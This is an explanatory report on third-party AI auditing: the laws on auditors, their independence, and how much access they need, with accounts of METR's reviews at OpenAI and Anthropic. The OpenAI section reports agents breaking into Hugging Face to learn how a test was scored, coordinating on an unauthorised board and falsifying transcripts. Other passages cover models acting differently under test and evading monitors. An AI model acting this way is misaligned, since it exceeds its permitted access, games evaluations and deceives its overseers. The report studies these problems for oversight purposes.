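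NYU Stern's centre gives two answers to the charge that audits are premature. First, companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and the law will create demand for auditors and methods. Second, the audit only compares a company with its own framework, so it does not need an agreed measure of safety. The second answer is more convincing, because the first is a prediction. Even before experts agree on which tests are best, auditors with access and technical skill can check whether a company ran the tests it promised. But judging companies by their own frameworks also means that a company with a weak framework can pass. The centre wants other states to set minimum standards for frameworks, which would bring back some of the disagreements that Illinois avoided.

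Voluntary commitments can take effect faster than laws. Audits under the law Illinois passed in 2026 start in 2028, whereas the accord's signatories are due to hire auditors about three months after signing. The signatories can revise the accord as the technology changes without waiting for a legislature, and it applies throughout the country. Its commitments also go further than the requirements in California or New York. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves questions open. Lawmakers will be able to see how the first audits go before deciding whether to copy the model, so any mistakes will not already be locked into statute.

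The accord also undermines the trade groups' objection that there are too few auditors. If six of the biggest AI companies can find suitable auditors by the end of 2026, a shortage is a poor reason not to require them in 2028. The companies' promise to hire auditors means less than it appears to if they cannot find suitable ones by then.

Critics object that a pledge is weakest when an audit is most useful. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the harm. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's controls do not reliably keep its agents inside a test environment, and that fixing them would delay a profitable release by six months. Under the accord, the auditor tells the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. If the board releases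 the model anyway, it breaks no law, and the accord does not require it to tell anyone. In Illinois, if the company had promised in its framework to keep agents contained, the auditor would have to report the problem and the company would have to publish at least a redacted account. Without that promise, the audit might not mention the problem.

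## Who may audit, and what makes an auditor independent?

Under most AI laws, the company being audited chooses and pays its own auditor. The EU vets certifiers before they start work, and California will require many AI auditors to register from 2029, but companies there still normally choose and pay their auditors, as developers do in Illinois. In an experiment in India, pollution auditors reported far more honestly when the companies they audited neither chose nor paid them and their work was rechecked.

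An audit raises four questions: who decides whether the auditor is competent, who chooses the auditor, who pays, and who checks the work. Laws often use the word "independent" to cover all four, but an auditor can do well on one and badly on another. A professor with no ties to the seller of the ranking system may not know how to test a language model. A skilled testing firm that earns half its income from the seller may hesitate to report a bad result.

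### Notified bodies and Illinois auditors

The EU focuses mainly on competence and supervision. An organisation that wants to become a notified body applies to a national authority, which assesses it and then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which can object. Article 31 of the AI Act requires the body to be independent of the provider, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. The body must not help design or sell high-risk systems, or do consultancy work that could compromise its judgement. The national authority can later restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, and the Commission can investigate doubts about a body's competence.

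The provider may still pick any designated body and pays its fees. A strict body can therefore lose customers to a lenient one, although the lenient one risks its designation. The main exception is biometric systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities, for which a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. Most hiring systems go through internal control, so the job applicants they assess don't benefit from a notified body's review.

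Illinois has no licensing system for the auditors that SB 315 requires, and relies on them to disclose their conflicts of interest. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it doesn't show whether another auditor would have reached a different conclusion.

### California's two laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state recognise expert auditors, and AB 1405 requires many auditors to register. Neither law requires any company to have an audit, although Fox-Sowell (2026) refers to "new audit requirements" in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*.

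Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designating independent verification organisations. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. A designated organisation may accept payment from those companies at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for ending a designation, for instance after a misleading audit report. The law sets no date for the first designations.

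The June draft of the bill would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and a tougher one for safety, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Technology trade associations opposed the bill. The final law has no commission. The agency sets criteria for the auditors and consults working groups on standards. These groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law also states that nobody has to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit to develop or use AI in California.

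A company may want an audit anyway because it could help in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive. Suppose a rejected applicant sues the seller of the ranking system for discrimination. The seller could cite its audit, and the applicant could reply that the auditor never compared ethnic groups. The law does not limit this rule to favourable audits, so a bad one could help the applicant. A company worried about a bad result therefore has a reason to choose an auditor it expects to be lenient, or to have no audit at all.

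AB 1405 is stricter because it makes registration compulsory. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering with the same agency, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An audit is covered if it assesses the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Someone who checks whether an employer's hiring tool meets California's privacy rules would have to register, but someone who only measures how often the tool agrees with recruiters probably would not.

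Auditors can register without proving their competence. To register, they supply their contact details, the laws they audit under, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words, and an operating procedure that lists the standards they apply. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors must assign teams that collectively have the necessary skills, but the law does not require the agency to check those skills in advance.

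AB 1405 bars several conflicts of interest:

- a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence (reasonable pay for the audit does not count by itself)
- auditing a system, process or control that the auditor materially helped to design or run
- seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the company while working on its audit
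- assigning someone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months and had a material role in the subject of the audit

An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, an auditor can begin job talks with the company days after signing a favourable report, as long as the two sides had not discussed a job before then.

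If someone reports misconduct, the agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years and may not punish employees who report violations. But the law does not provide for routine rechecks, so a careless auditor with satisfied clients may never face an investigation.

| Scheme | Who judges competence | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
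|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notified bodies | National authority, before designation | Usually the provider | The provider | National authority; the Commission can investigate |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Mainly the developer | The developer | The developer | No licensing body; the public and the state can read the report |
| California, SB 813 | State agency, before designation | The company, if it wants an assessment | Usually the company, at market rates | State agency can suspend or end the designation |
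| California, AB 1405 | The auditor, who must assign skilled staff | The company | Usually the company | State agency can investigate complaints |

California may soon add an audit requirement. Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to place evaluators inside the most advanced AI companies and whether to define what counts as an adequate audit (Johnson, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). By late November, he wanted action within 30 days on bills that would require outside oversight of large developers (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

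### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from factories. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to commission a yearly pollution audit and send the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. The economists worked with the regulator for two years on a trial with 473 plants, about half of which they moved, at random, to a new system:

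1. A lottery assigned an auditor to each plant.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. A separate technical team went back to randomly chosen plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the researchers measured 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings, on a combined measure of air and water pollution. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

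Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so a lack of skill does not explain the false reports under the old one. A law that tested only auditors' competence would have missed the problem. The plants received all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

### Which changes would work for AI?

Central payment, in which a regulator charges AI companies a fee and pays auditors from it, would be the easiest arrangement to copy. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to handle both accreditation and funding, on the grounds that companies currently produce their own safety evaluations or choose the vendors that do. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* adds that many assessors are small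 and can easily become dependent on the companies they evaluate. Central payment would remove the direct financial dependence, though an auditor might still need a company's goodwill to get access to its next model.

Assigning auditors by lottery suits markets with many similar products. If 200 companies sold hiring tools and 30 firms could audit them equally well, a regulator could match them at random. But there are only a few frontier developers, and auditing one may take months of preparation and rare skills. A lottery could pick someone who cannot do the job or who recently worked for the developer. A regulator could instead draw at random from a shortlist of qualified auditors without conflicts of interest, or choose the auditor itself.

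Rechecks could deter false reports even if they were fairly rare. Suppose a regulator rechecks one finding in five at random and always detects a false finding when it does. An auditor who falsifies ten findings then has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of being caught. A second team rechecking an AI audit would need the same version of the system, so the provider would have to keep it. The team would also have to repeat each test several times, since outputs vary. If that version is gone, the team could at least re-examine the records that AB 1405 requires auditors to keep.

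Paying auditors for accuracy would be the hardest to copy. An auditor can measure the dust from a chimney and compare it with a legal limit, but nobody has an equivalent measurement of whether a developer's safeguards against misuse are adequate. It might work for a narrow question, such as how often the ranking system disagrees with recruiters. Even then, two honest auditors who each checked 2,200 applications could easily get error rates a percentage point apart, so a regulator would have to allow for chance before cutting an auditor's pay.

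The Gujarat auditors also reported to a regulator that could penalise the plants, which probably helps explain why emissions fell. Many AI audits don't go to anyone with that power. Broadband Breakfast quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

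### Would strict rules leave anyone to do the work?

One objection is that too few people are competent to audit AI. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team (quoted in Krywko, 2026, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The British government also lists skills among the main problems in the AI assurance market (DSIT, *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*).

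Chiodo's standard makes sense for a full audit of a frontier developer, but most audits are narrower. A team testing the ranking system might need a statistician, a software engineer and someone who knows recruitment. Auditing a frontier developer's compliance with its own safety framework requires some technical specialists, but much of the work is reading records and interviewing staff.

The second objection is that people with the right skills often learned them at the companies they would audit, or hope to work there. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written its own conditions for independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that these conditions do not cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers. The conditions also require evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor, but do not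 expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator.

Bak-Coleman imagines a man who starts an AI company with his sister, later gives her his shares, and leaves to set up an evaluation group. Their father, who was also asked to invest in the company, funds the group through his charity. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. AB 1405 would forbid him to negotiate for the job during the audit, and would probably bar him from the audit if he had left the company within the past year. The family ties should fall under its general ban on relationships that impair independence. But he could take the job once the audit was over. Gaps like these leave outsiders relying on the evaluator's honesty, though they do not prove that any evaluator has softened a finding.

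The number of eligible auditors depends on how the rules define a conflict of interest, though developers may argue that rules strict enough to satisfy critics would leave none. Suppose 60 people can test a frontier model's hacking abilities, and 40 of them used to work for one of five developers, eight at each. Four of each eight left within the past year. A ban on anyone who has ever worked for any developer would leave 20 people. A ban only on people who left the company under audit within the past year would leave 56 for each audit. Rules about money should exclude even fewer people, because they can remove a financial conflict by selling shares but can't change where they have worked. A ban on joining the company for a year after the audit would deter some candidates, but it would not disqualify anyone willing to wait.

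Auditors can also lose independence during the work. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding outside evaluators in frontier companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that OpenAI supports, would do something similar, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who have a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends.

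Embedding gives evaluators a chance to see how a company really makes decisions, while an outsider working from documents may learn much less. Rotating the evaluators every year or two would limit friendships with staff, but it would also repeatedly replace people who have just learned how the company works. Amodei also says evaluators could publish their findings and that Anthropic could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, although the company would decide what was proprietary or sensitive.

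### The accountants' offer

Accountants have offered to help fill the gap. In EY's *AI assessments* (2025), Helen Brand, chief executive of the accountancy body ACCA, argues that professionals with the right skills and "ethical foundation" should lead AI assessments. Both organisations have a commercial interest, since EY sells professional services and ACCA's members would do some of the work.

Under California's AB 1405, licensed accountants count as meeting the law's rules on independence and audit reports if they follow their profession's own standards and cover the required subjects. If the state agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates.

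Accountants have licences they can lose, detailed rules about conflicts of interest, and long practice in gathering evidence that another auditor can follow. Most AI evaluators lack these. They are useful for checking whether a company followed its procedures, but don't help much in finding out whether a model can write a working cyberattack, so accountants would need specialists for that.

Financial auditing is also a poor model for the question of who pays. Companies pay their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. This arrangement did not prevent the false accounts at the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. Congress responded the following year, mainly by creating a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. It also restricted the other services these auditors could sell to clients, but clients continued to pay for their own audits. California's AI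 laws contain no comparable inspection programme.

Other auditing firms want rules too. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut. His firm would benefit, but the concern is reasonable. If a thorough audit takes six weeks and a superficial one takes a week, a client that only wants a certificate will choose the superficial one, which is cheaper, unless something makes its certificate worthless. The question is urgent for the White House accord because its signatories have promised to hire auditors by the end of December.

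### What a favourable audit covers

Even a competent, independent auditor can help a company mislead its customers if the audit is narrow. Suppose the seller of the ranking system hires a registered auditor to check only whether the system gives applicants the notices that state law requires. The system passes, and the seller advertises it as "independently audited AI". Employers may then assume that someone has tested the rankings.

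AB 1405 offers some protection by requiring the audit report to state the audit's scope and limitations, including any relevant matters the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access or evidence. But the auditor gives this report to the company, and the law does not require the company to publish it. Requiring anyone who advertises an audit to publish its scope and limitations would address the problem more directly.

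The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) sets out eight conditions for effective assessment, warning that a badly designed scheme may overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of New York City's law on hiring tools, whose audits appear too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Center's companion paper, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), argues that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. It also notes that even experts struggle to build evaluations that reliably measure what they intend to.

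That paper also warns about capture and "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast. A moat forms when rules are affordable for large companies but keep smaller rivals out. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of revenue at a company with $500 million in sales, but 10% at one with $10 million. The Illinois law avoids this by exempting smaller developers. The centre also notes that most industry proposals focus on catastrophic risks and may therefore miss harms to civil rights and liberties.

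## How much access does an auditor need?

An auditor with enough test results can compare a hiring system's average scores for two groups of applicants without seeing inside the model. Deeper access usually helps more with detecting false answers from the company or deceptive answers from the model during the auditor's tests. In two outside reviews of frontier developers in 2026, the reviewers saw much internal material, but the companies decided how much of it the public could read.

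### From public use to staff interviews

With the least access, an auditor uses a system as any customer would. A programming interface lets the auditor's software send thousands of requests. Some interfaces also return output probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next piece of text. Deeper access can include activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes between receiving an input and producing an answer, and weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, alter it or train it further.

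For the ranking system, each kind of access might help as follows:

| Access | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | Can hidden text in a CV move it up the list? | How often does the trick work across thousands of CVs? |
| Programming interface | Do men and women with similar CVs get different average scores? | How close was the model to giving a different answer? |
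| Output probabilities | Was a low score a near miss or a confident rejection? | Did the model infer the applicant's sex? |
| Internal activations | Do the model's internal states reflect an applicant's sex when the CV never mentions it? | Would a little more training bring back a bias that the developer removed? |
| Weights | Does retraining bring that bias back? | Did the developer train the model on the test questions? |
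| Training data | Do the test questions appear in it? | Which version of the model scored last month's applicants? |
| Logs | Which version was in use, and whom did it rank last? | Did managers know about a fault when they approved an update? |
| Documents and staff | Who knew about the fault, and what did they decide? | Does the repair work? |

An auditor who has the model's weights can run it to obtain activations, probabilities and answers. Access to training data, logs and staff must be arranged separately, and the AI company, the software company and the employer each control some of these. A full audit of the ranking system could therefore require agreements with all three.

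There is some evidence that deeper access helps auditors. Goyal and colleagues cite an "auditing game" by Marks and colleagues (2025), in which a team with access to a language model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team with access only through a programming interface did not.

Kim and colleagues rely more on interviews and records. Their method has separate interview questions for leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the people a system affects. The assessor also examines the data, models and test results. They tried the method on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They found the early results encouraging but want larger and longer studies.

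### An experiment with access, data and computing power

Debates about audits tend to focus on access to the model. Goyal and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, also asked how much data and computing power an auditor needs. They simulated the auditor with a "probe", a small neural network that learns one audit task from examples with known answers.

The experiment varied the auditor's access, data and computing power. Access started with the model's answer alone and extended to its hidden layers, the successive stages of calculation between input and answer. Data was measured by the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power by the number of adjustable parameters in the probe. Each combination was run 64 times with different random choices.

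| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe must find out | The size of the gap between two groups' average predictions | Whether a reported answer really belongs to the query | Whether a language model lied in its reply |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models (Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B) |
| Access | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, then six hidden layers |
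| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

To measure fairness, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model recommends 50% of men and 42% of women, the gap is 0.08. With moderately large probes, more queries cut the average error of this estimate by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the model's inner workings cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

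This is expected, because the gap depends only on the model's outputs. Suppose the ranking system shortlists about half the applicants in each group. With 50 test applications per group, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 20 percentage points, which could hide serious discrimination. With 5,000 per group, the margin falls to about 2 points.

In the manipulation test, a dishonest developer ran the model on a different case and reported that answer. The researchers made the substitution hard to spot by choosing a similar case that the model classified the other way with about the same confidence. They scored the probes by area under the curve, as the study of Epic's sepsis model did. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

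With access to only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the probe scored about 0.50 however much data or computing power it had. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The raw score thus added the most, although the paper's introduction describes the early hidden layers as the most helpful. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

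The test for lies used replies from a benchmark that instructed the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. Access to one hidden layer raised the average score from about 0.73 to 0.92 with 100 transcripts, and from 0.90 to 0.98 with 3,000. Most of the gain came from the layer nearest the output, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

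### When can one resource replace another?

More queries and a larger probe could largely replace access to the model's inner workings in the fairness task, but nothing could replace it in the manipulation task when the auditor saw only yes-or-no predictions. In lie detection, an auditor without access to hidden layers could make up most of the loss, but on average not quite all of it, by using 30 times as many transcripts. With Mistral, the extra transcripts did make up for the missing layers.

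The value of access also varied between language models. Probes given only the reply text scored 0.78 on Mistral but 0.91 on Gemma. A rule based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

The experiment is more useful for showing which resources matter than for setting exact requirements. The small classifiers took only five inputs and learned from synthetic data, whereas the ranking system reads whole CVs. The probes for the fairness task also trained on 1,155 other models whose gaps the researchers already knew. A real auditor rarely has such a collection, and is even less likely to have a collection of proven frauds. The trade-off charts show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, so a typical run would do worse. However, a better auditing method might achieve more with the same resources.

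The lie detectors also did much worse on new kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on others. For one kind, in which a model under pressure chose a different answer than usual, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More data often made these results slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had learned features specific to their training examples. An auditor usually will not know in advance how a model might lie, so 0.67 is a better guide to a real audit than 0.99.

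Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. For a bias audit of the ranking system, 10,000 free test queries could be more useful than the model's weights.

### How could a company mislead its auditor?

A company could give the auditor a more careful model than the one its customers use, or switch to that model whenever the auditor logs in. It could hand over only its best records, or arrange interviews only with staff who know nothing about a problem. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, even if the company is honest.

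To check for a substitute model, an auditor can send the same questions through an ordinary customer account that does not identify the auditor. Because answers vary, the auditor needs to compare many of them. The test works only if the models answer the questions differently.

An auditor who can inspect the company's servers can check more reliably whether the live model is the one that was tested, by comparing hashes of the two models' files. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code, so matching hashes mean the weights are the same. The auditor still has to confirm that customers' requests go to the inspected servers.

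A cryptographic proof could remove the need to inspect the servers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced a given response. The main obstacle is cost, which Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts at 70 to 95 times that of normal computing. A provider could instead prove one response in every 1,000, adding roughly 7% to 10% to its computing costs, but the auditor would have to choose those responses unpredictably.

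Such a proof would show that the ranking system used the audited model, but not that its rankings were fair. The software company could still have changed the rule that turns the model's answers into scores.

The auditor should choose the sample so that the company can't select only favorable records. Suppose 2% of an employer's 10,000 hiring records show a fault. If the employer picks the sample, the auditor may see none of the faulty records. If the auditor draws 150 records at random, the chance of seeing at least one faulty record is about 95% (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). This works only if the list of records is complete, so the auditor should check it against another source, such as the employer's count of applications.

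### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models. Ryan Greenblatt, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

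The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what was OpenAI using them for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of the test contribute to their misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have caused worse harm in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour, all of which METR had proposed for such investigations in an earlier post. The agreement also did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. The investigation could therefore explain much of what happened, but it could not establish whether OpenAI had done enough to prevent a similar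 incident.

The researchers received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on an unauthorised message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The team therefore could not rerun the model with different instructions to see what had caused the agents' behaviour. They also could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask the company for data.

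The team found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. According to early accounts, the agents were trying to steal the test's answers, but the team concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Agents had also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. This evidence of concealment is relevant to whether the breach had to be reported.

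The investigation also shows that a company's choice of records can affect the findings. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out in a draft that the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the board. With the larger set, the researchers realised that a name they had taken for a phase of the project belonged to an agent.

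To check the new set, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor could use the same method elsewhere. The method does not fully rule out manipulation, since OpenAI supplied both sets of records and the team had to rely partly on the company's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted.

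METR took no fee, but its team used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI also raised the limit on how much text the team could process per minute tenfold, which was necessary because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (pieces of text). The team used GPT-5.6 Sol, the released OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, for most of the reading. The model made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for a draft chart, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. Using another company's model would have avoided this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to let a rival process its transcripts.

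OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so they paraphrased some of the others. METR states that the report notes any other removals by OpenAI that were important to the conclusions.

The researchers also acknowledge worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This worry affected some of their decisions during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

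### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic lasted longer and addressed a broader question: how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews. METR again took no payment but used free tokens, mostly for data analysis.

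According to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic showed METR data on how it trains its models, how much computing power it uses for each kind of training, and how unreleased models score on benchmarks. METR also saw analyses of how much AI speeds up the work and forecasts for a future model. An auditor could not get any of this by querying a model through a programming interface.

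METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep rivals from using confidential details to speed up their own work. The redacted material included an analysis of possible research bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz.

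METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but cannot judge it. The main public measure, an index of benchmark scores, had grown 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. A reader with only the public evidence could reasonably settle on a lower figure than METR's.

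The redactions matter more because the hidden evidence is ambiguous. METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible readings and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained uncertain. Another expert might have interpreted it differently, but only people with Anthropic's permission could see it.

Private access revealed a difference between Anthropic's internal and published accounts. In its August risk report, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought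 it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A reviewer with less access can still find a weak argument. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. METR could show that the survey was poor evidence from how Anthropic had conducted it, but needed much more internal data to make its own estimate of the speed-up.

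### Can auditors see secrets without spreading them?

Developers have good reasons to restrict access. Documents can reveal trade secrets, logs can expose users' private information, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Even access through a programming interface carries risks. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used one to extract training data, copy a model's abilities or get round its safeguards.

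Trade secrets are a better reason to limit what auditors publish than to limit what they see. In both reviews, the companies showed METR sensitive material and then controlled what it published. For METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave access to internal models' reasoning and approved the non-public evidence that appeared, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. But a company can use the same control to hide something embarrassing. It could reduce suspicion of this by letting a second evaluator read the full version and publish any disagreement.

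A secure room gives some protection against leaks and theft, because the auditor works at the company's offices, on its computers, and takes away only approved results. The six days at OpenAI were close to this arrangement. The company can also run the auditor's tests itself and hand over only the results. In the lie-detection experiment, nearly all the benefit of access came from one hidden layer, so an auditor might need that layer's output but not a copy of the weights.

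Such arrangements also give a dishonest company more chances to cheat. A company that runs the auditor's code itself, for example, could use a different model or alter the results. The less an auditor can copy and check elsewhere, the more important it is to verify which model produced the evidence.

Protecting users' privacy is easier for some audit questions than for others. An auditor can use invented applications to test the ranking system for bias without exposing anyone. Finding out what happened to real applicants requires their records. The employer could let the auditor's software count how many people from each group reached the top 20 without showing the auditor any names or CVs. If a group had only one applicant, though, the count would reveal whether that person reached the top 20.

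Embedded evaluators may grow too close to the company's staff, but they have more time to learn which records to request. METR had a temporary arrangement of this kind at Anthropic for 11 weeks. Earlier in 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing the defences of part of Anthropic's internal monitoring for agents, as METR announced in March. An auditor who only read documents could confirm that such monitoring existed, but would struggle to tell how easily an agent could evade it.

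Legal protection would help researchers who have no agreement with a company. Abraham and Bucknall found that some developers' terms of service restrict benchmarking. Under a "safe harbor" (Longpre et al., 2024, cited in Goyal et al.), a company would promise not to sue or ban people who test its systems in good faith. Because anyone could claim to be a researcher, the company might ask testers to register first and report dangerous flaws privately.

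A safe harbour would be most useful for questions that researchers can answer by querying a system many times, such as whether a chatbot gives worse advice to one group of users. But they would still need the company's cooperation, or a law that compels it, to see activations, logs or internal warnings.

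## What can a regulator see, order and punish?

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, demand their documents and test their models. By early December it had only asked questions. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also force companies to hand over documents, but it usually cannot fine them for a first offence. The UK's AI Security Institute can test a model only if the developer agrees.

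### Who supervises the ranking system?

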